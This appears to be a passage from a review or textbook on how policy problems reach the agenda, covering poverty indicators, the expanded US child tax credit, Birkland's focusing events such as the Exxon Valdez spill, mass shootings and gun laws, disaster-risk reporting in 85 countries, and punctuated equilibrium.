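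Legislators also give more weight to numbers from some agencies than from others. *Show Me the Numbers*, a study of agencies that report to legislatures on higher education, found that an agency could gain influence over bills by including data in its reports, but only in centralised systems. The paper suggests that centralised agencies are better equipped to back their arguments with figures. Legislators may also find it easier to ignore numbers when several bodies send them competing ones.

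Advocates fight over how an indicator is constructed because it is much harder to change once people have accepted it. A group that gets its preferred definition adopted doesn't have to argue for it again every year. Kristensen and colleagues observe that politicians and journalists cite unemployment and crime rates without disclaimers, and that people tend to forget any political bias that went into them.

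### Two measures of child poverty

The official US poverty measure dates from the 1960s. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, calculated the poverty line as three times the cost of a minimal diet, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since raised the line with inflation but changed little else. A family counts as poor if its cash income before tax is below the line, which in 2022 was just under $30,000 for a couple with two children. Food stamps, housing subsidies and tax credits don't count as income. Leaving them out mattered little when Orshansky did her work, because those programmes were small or did not exist.

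Since 2011 the Census Bureau has also published a supplemental measure, based on the recommendations of a National Academy of Sciences panel. This measure adds benefits and tax credits to a family's income and subtracts taxes, medical costs and work expenses, including childcare. Its poverty line depends on what families spend on basic needs such as food, clothing and housing, and varies with local housing costs.

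The bureau published figures for 2022 on both measures in September 2023.

| Measure | What counts as income | Children in poverty, 2021 | Children in poverty, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Cash income before tax | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Supplemental | Cash income plus benefits and tax credits, minus taxes and certain expenses | 5.2% | 12.4% |

Child poverty fell slightly on the official measure, by an amount within the survey's margin of error. But it more than doubled in a year on the supplemental measure, an increase of about 5 million poor children.

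Anyone who relied on the official measure could say there was no new problem, though about one American child in seven was still poor and that old problem might well deserve attention. Those who used the supplemental measure could say that millions of children had just fallen into poverty and that government should find out why. Or they could compare 2022 with 2019, before the pandemic, when the supplemental rate for children was between 12 and 13 per cent, and describe 2022 as a return to normal after two exceptional years.

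The official measure does not help decide between the last two positions. It ignores tax credits, and most of the government help that families gained in 2021 and lost in 2022 came through the tax system, so the measure would have stayed about the same however much difference the money made. The supplemental measure is better suited but has two weaknesses. The bureau estimates tax credits from reported income instead of counting payments, so it may include money that some families never claimed. The measure's poverty line also rose quickly in 2022 along with prices and rents. Neither weakness plausibly explains a rise of 7 percentage points. Whether that rise was a new problem or the return of an old one depends on whether 2019 or 2021 is the right standard, which cannot be determined by measuring poverty.

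### Feedback

Feedback, Kingdon's third channel, is information about a programme, whereas an indicator measures a condition whatever its cause. *Defining a policy 'problem'*, a teaching text from the Queensland University of Technology, divides feedback into formal kinds, such as official reports and inquiries, and informal kinds, such as press coverage and meetings. Feedback need not come from statistics; a legislator whose office gets forty calls a week about late benefit payments is also receiving it.

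The same number can be both an indicator and feedback. The supplemental poverty rate is an indicator of how many children are poor, but in 2022 and 2023 people in Washington also used it as feedback on the expanded child tax credit. In March 2021, as part of its pandemic relief, Congress had expanded the credit for one year. It raised the maximum from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and made the full amount available to parents with little or no income, who had previously received part of it or nothing. From July to December the government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments. President Biden wanted to extend the expansion, but the Senate was evenly divided, and that December Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, said he would not vote for the bill that contained the extension.

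Information about the programme reached people at different speeds. Parents knew in January 2022 that the monthly payment had stopped. Researchers at Columbia University, who were already estimating monthly poverty, soon put the child poverty rate at 12.1 per cent for December and 17.0 per cent for January. Monthly rates run higher than annual ones because families receive some of their income in lump sums, such as tax refunds. The Census Bureau did not publish the record low in child poverty for 2021 until September 2022, and it published the subsequent rise a year later. Congress therefore let the expansion lapse before it had an official estimate of the payments' effect.

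The feedback was also less clear than the jump from 5.2 to 12.4 per cent makes it look, because other help ended at about the same time, notably the 2021 stimulus payments, worth $1,400 for most people. Census Bureau researchers estimated that the expansion alone kept about 2.1 million children out of poverty in 2021, about two fifths of the later rise. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that supported the expansion, estimated that it would have kept about 3 million children out of poverty if it had still been in force in 2022, more than half of the rise. The estimates differ partly because they start from different years, with different amounts of other help. On either estimate, the end of the expansion explains a large part of the rise but not all of it.

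Biden blamed the increase on a deliberate choice by Republicans in Congress, which put it in the intentional cell of Stone's table. Opponents of the expansion were more concerned with feedback about its effect on work. Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and other economists had predicted that a permanent version would lead about 1.5 million parents to leave their jobs, because they would no longer need earnings to qualify. Most studies of the six months of payments found little or no change in employment. That is evidence against a large immediate effect, but parents knew the payments were temporary, and few people would leave a job over money that was due to stop in December.

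In January 2024 the House voted 357 to 70 for a smaller expansion of the credit, but the bill failed in the Senate that August. The subject had reached what Kingdon called the decision agenda. The poverty figures probably helped, but the bill also contained tax breaks for business, which won it many supporters.

Congress could have this argument because the Census Bureau was already running the survey. Many programmes have no such source of data. Sarah James, who compared failed juvenile justice policies in Texas and Washington State, argues that officials acknowledge a failure only where the state can collect the relevant data, which she distinguishes from being able to analyse them. Even skilled analysts cannot identify a failure if the state kept no record of what happened to the young people. Her evidence comes from two states and one field of policy, but if she is right, a government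 can protect a failing programme from criticism by not collecting information about it.

### Do indicators move agendas?

Researchers have long assumed that indicators affect the agenda but have seldom tested this assumption. Nearly 69 per cent of the studies in Jones and colleagues' 2016 review referred to indicators, but DeLeo found that most mentioned them only in passing, typically noting that a rise in cases had worried officials. In their guide for researchers, DeLeo and colleagues cite DeLeo and Duarte's 2022 article *Does Data Drive Policymaking?* as an example of the more systematic work that has followed.

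In a much larger test than most, Kristensen and colleagues took 17 conditions that have an established statistic, such as unemployment, road accidents, carbon dioxide emissions and the number of asylum seekers. They matched each statistic with the questions that members of parliament asked about that subject in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. This gave them more than 220,000 questions from various periods between 1960 and 2015. They measured attention to a subject as its share of all questions asked in a country in a year, which averaged 1.88 per cent. To compare the statistics, they put each one on a scale from 0, the best value that any of the seven countries recorded, to 1, the worst.

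Their model relates each year's change in attention to the change in the indicator that year and its level the year before. The two effects were almost the same size. Members asked more questions when a number got worse and also when it was already bad, and a move from the best value to the worst raised a subject's share of questions by about one percentage point. Real changes are much smaller. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, its share of questions rose by 0.04 points, and a typical variation in unemployment (one standard deviation, or about 4.6 points) changed that share by 0.18 points. This is about a tenth of the average subject's share, so the effect is modest.

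Comparison with other countries had a separate effect. For unemployment, a typical gap between a country and the average of the others had an effect of 0.30 points. Kristensen and colleagues cite Denmark, where roughly average school test results caused alarm because Sweden and Finland had done better.

Members' attention rose when an indicator got worse, but improvements had no detectable effect. This may help explain why officials whose programmes are working find it hard to interest anyone in the results. In comparisons with other countries, however, doing better made as much difference as doing worse.

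The study has several limitations. Asking a question in parliament is easy, and opposition members ask most of them, although the main results held up in the three countries where government members also ask many. The model compares each country with its own past on each subject, so the finding about levels means that members pay more attention when a number is worse than usual for their country. It doesn't show whether a condition that has always been bad gets the attention it deserves. Kristensen and colleagues also chose subjects with a single accepted statistic, and left out others, such as endangered species, because the figures covered too few years or countries. The indicators they tested had therefore already passed through every step described above, so the results may not apply to subjects such as AI risk, where people still disagree about what to count.

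Climate change is a harder test because it has many possible indicators, and most of them change slowly. In *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011) used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the US Climate Extremes Index, which tracks how much of the country is having unusual temperatures, drought or rainfall. Earlier studies had looked at how hot summers and droughts affected attention, but according to Liu and colleagues, nobody had tested long-term indicators of the climate as a whole.

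Liu and colleagues used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past values and those of all the others. This suits the subject because journalists and members of Congress pay attention to each other, and both tend to keep talking about whatever they were talking about last year. The method can separate these habits from the effect of an indicator. It shows whether changes in one series tend to come before changes in another, which is weaker than showing that one causes the other. Besides the indicators, they included high-profile international events, feedback from climate science and the partisan balance in Congress. They concluded that indicators, events and scientific feedback generally raise attention but may work differently in the media and in Congress.

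Their result supports Kingdon, but it doesn't show that the carbon dioxide figures drove the year-to-year changes in attention. The concentration rose every year of the study, from about 325 parts per million in 1969 to about 380 in 2005. That rise may help to explain why attention was greater at the end of the period than at the beginning, but it can't easily explain why attention surged in some years and fell back in others. The index of extremes, which goes up and down, is a better candidate for explaining those changes.

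It is also not enough for people to understand the problem. *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making* (Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2007 survey of 833 American adults, of whom 74 per cent correctly identified burning fossil fuels as the main cause of rising greenhouse gases. But when respondents rated their concern about ten issues, climate change came eighth, behind issues such as energy, terrorism and the economy. Fewer than one in five expected it to have a significant impact on the United States within ten years. Only about 7 per cent of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, so these percentages are rough.

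Other evidence suggests that the size of a harm is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. More than 70,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2017, and 47,600 of those deaths involved opioids. *Treatment vs punishment* (Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, 2021) notes that this toll exceeds that of any earlier US drug epidemic, yet opioids seem to have received less public attention, press coverage and legislation than crack cocaine did in the 1980s and 1990s. *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (DeLeo and Chow, 2024) measured how all three streams affected the attention Massachusetts state politicians gave to climate adaptation, and traced the change in attention largely to the politics stream, particularly the election of a Republican governor.

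### When numbers need a push

Kingdon did not expect indicators to be enough on their own. In a passage quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he wrote that problems "need a little push" before people in government attend to them, and that the push usually comes from a disaster, a powerful symbol or something that happens to a policymaker personally. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that dozens of subjects have worrying statistics and groups eager to publicise them, so something has to make one subject stand out.

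An indicator can sometimes draw policymakers' attention on its own if it rises fast enough, which is one reason *During Disaster* finds no sharp line between indicators and events. The evidence comes mainly from DeLeo's 2018 study of American policy on pandemic influenza and Ebola. In *Data Matters…Sometimes*, DeLeo (2017) explains that nearly all earlier work within Kingdon's framework had treated indicators qualitatively, whereas he built a statistical model. He chose infectious diseases because health agencies count the cases and few people dispute the counts.

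DeLeo distinguishes rapid from gradual accumulation. In rapid accumulation, cases pile up within weeks or months. The swine influenza pandemic of 2009 was hundreds of times larger than the outbreaks of avian influenza earlier in the decade, and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 was more than 15 times larger than all previous Ebola outbreaks combined. Rapid accumulation nearly always got the government's attention. But it produced few new national laws or programmes, because officials were busy managing the emergency and policy entrepreneurs had no time to build support for a proposal.

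A gradual rise in an indicator usually gets no response. Congress largely ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s, for example. But DeLeo finds that officials are much more likely to change policy when they do notice a slow rise. Avian influenza kept breaking out in Southeast Asia between 2004 and 2007 without becoming a pandemic. By the end of 2005 there had been fewer than 150 confirmed human cases worldwide and none in the United States, but about half of those patients had died, and scientists warned that the virus might start to spread easily between people. Congress passed two laws in response. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 protected vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits, and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies.

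The contrast makes sense in Kingdon's terms, because a slow rise leaves time to develop a proposal and find the votes for it. But it rests on very few cases, and the slow rise may not fully explain the successful one. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, before either law passed, and the failures of the federal response gave Congress separate reasons to reorganise emergency planning. How much the rapid cases achieved also depends on whether emergency spending counts as a change in policy. In December 2014 Congress approved more than $5 billion in emergency funds to fight Ebola, which was a large response even if it created few lasting programmes.

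DeLeo doubts that the pattern holds everywhere. Public health has a long tradition of basing decisions on data, whereas politicians argue over how to measure the economy, and industry groups dispute temperature records to weaken the case for action on climate change. Even for disease, he concludes, numbers lead to policy only if organised interests are ready to fight over it. For avian influenza, those interests included vaccine manufacturers, who wanted protection from lawsuits before they would commit to making a pandemic vaccine.

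## Focusing events and what they change

Kingdon thought most problems need a push, which often comes from a focusing event. He used the term for disasters that "bowl over" everything else on the agenda, for symbols, and for policymakers' personal experiences. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, then a new and very expensive X-ray machine, which people in Washington treated as shorthand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought such symbols mostly strengthen worries people already have. Personal experience moved Senator Pete Domenici, whose daughter had schizophrenia, to spend years pressing for laws to make insurers cover mental illness on the same terms as other illnesses.

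Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, has done much to make this loose idea testable. He would limit it to disasters. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) points out that the spread of a symbol and a politician's private experience have no definite time and place. Advocates also promote symbols constantly, so it is hard to say when one began to have an effect. He also excludes protests and other planned events, because surprise is what sends everyone looking for an explanation at once.

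### Birkland's definition

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, lists five features that allow an event to focus attention. The event is sudden, so nobody has a response ready for it. It is rare, because people get used to frequent events. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls on a particular place or on a "community of interest", such as the passengers of one airline or the users of one AI system. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials and companies cannot settle the matter quietly first.

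A focusing event must involve concentrated harm, which explains why air crashes get more attention than road deaths, although driving is more dangerous. A plane crash kills many people at once in one place, while cars kill a few at a time all over the country. In Kingdon's transport interviews, every mention of an aviation accident came in 1979. A DC-10 had crashed in Chicago that May, and an airliner and a light aircraft had collided over San Diego the previous September.

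Birkland calls an event with these features a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell how much attention it will attract until afterwards. He describes his theory as "retrodictive", meaning that it explains events after the fact. In his early work he looked for effects in the two years after an event, though he accepts that some effects come and go much faster and others take longer. Many events have all these features and still change very little.

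### How an oil spill ended a deadlock

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television viewers across the United States saw blackened beaches and dying seabirds while the oil was still spreading. Birkland thinks the setting added to the shock, because Americans regarded Alaska as wilderness and would have been less surprised by a spill in an industrial harbour. He also wonders whether the spill would have mattered as much twenty years earlier, when it was harder to send pictures from a remote place. A 1969 spill did matter a great deal, but it was off Santa Barbara, within easy reach of Los Angeles television stations.

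A subject like tanker safety is normally handled by a small circle of specialists in a few congressional committees, the Coast Guard and the companies concerned. Many such circles work side by side on different subjects. After a disaster, Congress as a whole and the president take an interest, but they can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that when a subject gets more attention, most of the new attention is critical. This makes it harder for the specialists to defend arrangements they have run for years.

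Interest groups understand this and act on it. E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist, argued in 1960 that the outcome of a dispute depends on who takes part, so the losing side wants to bring more people in and the winning side wants to keep them out. Birkland found both tactics in testimony to Congress. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups appeared at hearings more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*.

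The people who want change then claim that existing policy has failed, and that their own proposal would have prevented the harm or limited it. In 1989 they already had a proposal, a law to make shipowners pay for spills, which Congress had been arguing about since the mid-1970s. One of the main obstacles was disagreement over whether it should override stricter state laws. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against the final version. The act required new tankers to have double hulls, made shipowners liable for more of the cost of a spill, and left the state laws in force.

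Birkland credits public outrage over the spill with ending fourteen years of deadlock. That is probably right, but other things helped. George Mitchell of Maine, who had long opposed overriding the states, became Senate majority leader less than three months before the spill. Three more ships also spilled oil in American waters within about a day in June 1989, and another did so off southern California the following February. Kingdon thought that people can dismiss one accident as a fluke, but that a second one soon afterwards looks like a trend.

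### Three Mile Island

Ten years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its fuel melted. It was the most serious accident at a nuclear power plant in American history. Birkland found that its results were less concrete than the oil spill's, although many people believe that it ended the growth of the nuclear industry.

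He gives two reasons. The first is that the accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody, so the nuclear industry could present it as a success. The oil companies could hardly do that after their spill, when volunteers were washing seabirds. Nuclear industry representatives were much more willing to testify than the oil companies had been, and they argued that the plant's backup systems had protected the public as intended.

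The second reason is that people had already taken sides on nuclear power. Until the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, controlled nuclear policy with a single congressional committee. Baumgartner and Jones found that this arrangement had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident, and that civilian nuclear power was by then "for all practical purposes, dead". The decline therefore began before the accident, though the accident may have made recovery harder.

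The two cases differ in both damage and politics, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. Birkland used a wider set of data, covering earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how much the agenda grew around each event and compared this with the number of deaths, the value of the damage and the number of people who might reasonably be affected. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most of the events changed which issues dominated debate in their field and that they could bring new groups into it. The effects varied with the type of event and the people already working on the subject.

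Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy buildings, and neither has an obvious culprit, but they prompted different policy responses. Seismologists and engineers had spent years pressing for measures to limit earthquake damage, and in 1977 Congress set up a national programme to do so. No comparable group of experts pressed for measures to limit hurricane damage, so debate after a hurricane was mostly about relief for the places it had hit. This suggests that the response to a disaster depends heavily on whether anyone was working on prevention beforehand.

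### Events with several meanings

Birkland originally thought that a focusing event makes a problem clearer, because officials examine what went wrong, learn the causes and narrow the argument to a few explanations. By 2019 he thought this account was at best incomplete. He had assumed that more attention and information would lead to more agreement, and he had measured how much people talked after an event without studying what they said. In a field where disasters are common, specialists may also learn almost nothing from another one.

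In his revised account, a large event becomes a symbol, and rival groups give it whatever meaning suits their proposals. This is slightly awkward because he wants to keep symbols out of the definition of a focusing event. He answers that the event comes first and the symbol develops from it, so a researcher can still date the event.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how many meanings one event can have. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and forced their way into poorly protected cockpits. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but the attacks did not literally focus its attention on them, because it also took up bomb detectors, controls on airport workers and other ideas that aviation specialists had discussed for years. Political leaders mostly described the attacks as an assault on American values and said much less about failures of airport security. That description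 suited supporters of the Patriot Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks. The act made terrorism easier to prosecute, and many of its provisions were measures that conservatives had wanted for years.

People embarrassed by an event may later exploit it. *Conclusions: The Politics of Crisis Exploitation* gives the example of Bush, who first tried to prevent an independent inquiry into the September 11 attacks and later used it to his political advantage. Michael Brown, however, had to resign as head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency after Hurricane Katrina.

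School shootings have attracted an even wider range of explanations. In April 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado murdered twelve other students and a teacher. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that the causal stories told afterwards in the news were much like those told in Congress. People blamed guns, violent video games, pop music, lax parents and a lack of money for programmes to prevent violence. The federal laws that followed mainly set harsher penalties for school shooters and funded school security and other measures to prevent violence.

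Congress had little power to act on most of the other explanations. The Constitution protects music and video games, and states and local districts run the schools. Congress did have the power to pass gun control. In May 1999 the Senate voted for background checks at gun shows, with Vice President Al Gore breaking a tie, but the measure never became law. Birkland attributes the failure of gun control in Congress to the influence of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners.

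Birkland hypothesizes from cases like these that the number of proposals rises sharply after an event, then falls as people discover which are unconstitutional or could never pass. Groups that want change should therefore put forward as many ideas as they can early, while their opponents need only hold out until attention fades. After a shooting, for example, the NRA says that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and foolish to legislate in haste.

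Birkland also suggests that ambiguity can help a law pass, because people who disagree about what an event means can still support the same bill. If everyone knew exactly what had caused a disaster, those who stood to lose from a remedy might fight it harder. He thinks repeated school shootings may be an example, but he has not tested this.

### Attention, law and learning

People who say that a disaster "led to change" may mean that the public and officials paid attention, that a legislature passed a law, or that someone learned how to prevent or limit the harm. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, treats both attention and learning as part of how an event leads to a change in policy. In practice, any of the three can occur without the others.

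Congress passed the Patriot Act before it had learned much from the September 11 attacks. It did not set up the independent inquiry into the attacks until late 2002, more than a year after passing the act, and the inquiry reported only in 2004. By then Congress had also created the Department of Homeland Security. Both measures may have been good, but Congress did not base them on a full investigation.

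Three Mile Island led to much more learning than the legislation that followed suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. The companies that ran the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another accident at any plant would ruin them all. By the industry's own count, unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. Other things were changing too, so not all of the decline can be attributed to the accident.

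Learning can also take many years. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, and investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a nearly empty tank. Engineers had long known about this danger, and according to Birkland, the designers of the aircraft, a Boeing 747, had considered early on filling the tank with inert gas. The Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule to reduce the danger in 2008, twelve years after the crash.

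The *Exxon Valdez* spill affected all three outcomes. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the average size of a spill by 62 per cent in tanker accidents and 20 per cent in barge accidents. This is evidence that the law Congress passed after the spill, which required double hulls, reduced the harm.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

Case studies like these can't show how often an event leads to a law, because researchers tend to choose events that people remember. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, avoids this problem. It covers more than 20,000 gun bills from state legislatures over the 25 years to 2014, about 3,200 of which became law, and compares states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. Nobody can predict which state will have the next shooting,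 so if more bills appear in the states that had one, the shooting is probably the reason.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent over the following year. The average state considered about 16 a year, so that is two or three more bills. The effect was larger when a shooting got more news coverage. Mass shootings account for well under 1 per cent of US gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting led to dozens of times as many new bills as an ordinary gun murder did.

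The results for laws were different, and depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states where Republicans were in control, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Where Democrats were in control, Luca and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the laws passed. This fits Birkland's point about ambiguity, since someone who thinks an armed teacher could have stopped the killer will see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns. Campaigners for gun control therefore could not count on a shooting to help them, even though shootings reliably led to more bills.

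The method compares states with one another, so it misses any effect that a shooting has on the whole country. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and New York passed a strict gun law a month later. The study's main comparison would count New York as a state without a shooting, which would make the effect on new laws look smaller than it was. The doubling is also a smaller change than it sounds, because most states pass only a few gun laws a year.

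The pattern may have changed since 2014. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that gun control groups had become better organised and that he expected them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made news. In 2018 a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within a month the state's Republican legislature had raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and allowed police to ask a court to take guns from dangerous people. In 2019 Birkland still thought that the NRA's influence ruled out effective gun control at the federal level. Three years later, after shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first major gun law in almost thirty years. The law was modest, mainly tightening checks on buyers under 21 and paying for state programmes.

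### Natural disasters in 85 countries

Evidence from natural disasters gives less reason to expect governments to learn from bad events. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used progress reports that 85 countries made under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning, education and emergency preparation. The study tested whether average scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries that had suffered more floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards in the first period.

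They used records of 10,976 events since 1970 to compare each country's disasters with its own past. This matters because the theory is about shocks, and a flood that is ordinary in Bangladesh would be extraordinary in many other countries. They measured the number of events, deaths and people affected, and the economic loss.

About three quarters of the countries reported some progress, although the average gains in the five policy areas were only 0.15 to 0.25 of a point. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, whichever measure Nohrstedt and colleagues used. There were a few exceptions. For example, countries with heavier economic losses reported more progress in preparing for emergencies and in making disaster risk a priority, but this depended on how far back the comparison went.

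Chile and Japan show how much individual countries can differ. Both are rich and lost several times as much as usual to disasters in the first period. Chile's losses included a huge earthquake in 2010, and Japan's included the tsunami of March 2011 and the Fukushima nuclear accident it caused. Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study, 0.85 of a point, while Japan reported none.

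Japan's score is also a reason to be cautious about the data. In 2012 Japan responded to the accident by replacing its nuclear safety agency with a more independent one. A score based on 22 general activities can miss an important reform like this. A quick response to a disaster in 2008 could also raise a government's score in the first period and make its later progress look smaller. The governments also graded themselves, and the scores do not measure whether people became safer. The study is good evidence against the claim that disasters generally lead governments to report better policies, but weaker evidence about what happens after a single catastrophe.

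One explanation for such results is that disasters make prevention both more popular and harder to afford. *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models this mathematically for climate change. Voters in the model give too much weight to a recent disaster when they judge future risk, so they become keener on cutting emissions. But the disaster also destroys part of the economy, and the government needs money to rebuild. Public concern can therefore rise while policy stays the same or weakens.

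This theory is about climate policy, and it does not easily fit the results from the 85 countries. Rich countries' scores rose slightly less on average than poor countries' scores, but they should have risen more if a shortage of money were the main obstacle. Nohrstedt and colleagues also say that their analysis does not show that spending on relief and rebuilding was the cause. They put more emphasis on institutional inertia and on how each country's politics affects what people do with an event.

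Another possibility is that one disaster is not enough and that experience has to accumulate. Kristin O'Donovan's 2017 article on "aggregate focusing events" considers accumulated disaster experience alongside the idea of a single decisive event. The study of 85 countries offers a rough test and does not support the idea, since countries with more disasters than usual did not report more progress. But Kingdon meant something narrower, such as two air crashes within a year, which a count of all floods, storms and earthquakes over several years could easily miss. Accumulation may also have the opposite effect, as Birkland suggests that events may stop focusing attention when they become frequent.

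### Could anyone know in advance?

One objection to the concept of focusing events, as to that of policy windows, is that researchers identify them only afterwards. If researchers call an event "focusing" because attention followed it, then focusing events attract attention by definition, and the claim doesn't help predict the effects of the next disaster.

Birkland partly answers this objection by calling the events "potential" focusing events. Researchers can then pick out events by their features and check whether attention followed, so the theory can turn out to be wrong. But one of the features he lists, that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, requires a good deal of news coverage, which is close to the outcome he wants to explain. Birkland also acknowledges that researchers tend to study fields known for disasters, which may make events in general look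 more powerful than they are.

The features of an event don't predict much about how policy will change. Birkland, in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, admits that his original models relied on these features and ignored the state of the policy and politics streams. He wanted a new model that would predict when the streams are likely to come together. In the gun study, for example, similar shootings had different effects on the law depending on which party controlled the legislature.

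In a proper advance test, researchers would first list events without looking at the response to them. The disaster database that Nohrstedt and colleagues used is a good model because it has fixed rules for inclusion. It includes any event that kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. The researchers would also need to record which groups were organised before each event, whether they had a proposal ready and who held power. They would have to predict whether attention, law or learning would change, how, and by when. They would also need to compare the results with places that had no such event, because legislatures pass laws without one too.

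Luca and colleagues come close to this standard. They counted shootings by a fixed definition, used states without shootings for comparison, and divided the states by party control, which is known before a shooting happens. But they found the difference between Republican and Democratic states in past data rather than predicting it. The next step would be to test whether the difference also holds for shootings since 2014. Florida's response to Parkland is a clear exception.

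## Competition for attention and why problems fade

Even a severe disaster competes for attention with whatever else officials and journalists have to deal with that week. This competition helps explain why governments neglect some well-known dangers for decades, and why they often move on from a problem before they have solved it.

### Why neglect ends suddenly

Baumgartner and Jones, following the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, call the simultaneous work of many specialist circles, such as the one that handled tanker safety before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, "parallel processing". They use "serial processing" for the way Congress as a whole or the president takes up a few subjects at a time. Cairney (2011) remarks in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* that decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others.

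Specialists can keep a subject to themselves for a long time. Ministers rely on civil servants for advice, and civil servants rely on outside organisations, which supply information and help carry out policy in return for influence over it. This exchange suits both sides whichever party is in power. Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly when these specialists also control how other people understand the subject. Its members discourage outsiders by presenting the problem as solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else. A member who loses an argument has good reason not to complain in public, because a wider debate would reduce every member's influence.

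US pesticide policy was one of these monopolies. In the 1950s the Department of Agriculture, the farm committees in Congress and the chemical manufacturers treated pesticides mainly as a way to raise crop yields. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described them as poisons that killed birds and might harm people. Opponents of DDT, the best-known pesticide, then went to court, where the farm committees had no say. Political scientists call this search for a friendlier institution "venue shopping". In 1970 President Nixon moved pesticide regulation to the new Environmental Protection Agency, which banned nearly all uses of DDT two years later. Describing pesticides as poisons brought in new people, who took the issue to new institutions, and the disputes there attracted still more attention.

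Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium", after a theory in evolutionary biology. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* bases their theory on political institutions and on bounded rationality, the limits on how much information people can take in and weigh. Evidence of trouble builds up without changing policy while senior officials are dealing with other issues, so they have a lot to correct when they finally look at it.

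Jones, Baumgartner and James True looked for this pattern in US federal spending since the Second World War. If officials adjusted each programme in proportion to the evidence about it, the yearly percentage changes should form roughly a bell curve. Instead, there were more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones. This fits the theory, but the many vetoes in American government could produce a similar result even if officials paid perfect attention. Spending would stay the same until a proposal had enough support to overcome them. The theory allows for such obstacles, so the budget figures can't show how much of the pattern comes from limited attention.

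### Public arenas

Limited attention also affects people outside government. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, charities and churches, where people discuss and promote them. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. The paper's examples are a newspaper's column space, the number of hearings a congressional committee can hold and the money a foundation has to give away. These capacities grow little when conditions worsen, so one problem usually gains space at the expense of another.

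Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the outcome of competition for attention as a hierarchy. A few problems become widely known. A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view. Most get little attention, regardless of how much harm they do.

Hilgartner and Bosk thought a problem was more likely to survive this selection if people could present it dramatically, if it seemed new, and if it suited the culture and politics of the day. A problem also does better if it fits an arena's routines, as when a report comes out just before a committee votes. Drama wears off with repetition, so advocates have to keep finding new facts and images, and sometimes a new definition of the problem. Success in one arena also spreads to others, because reporters cover hearings and legislators read newspapers. In June 1988, for example, the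 climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Scientists had given similar warnings for years with little effect, but Hansen spoke during a severe drought and heatwave, and his testimony was front-page news.

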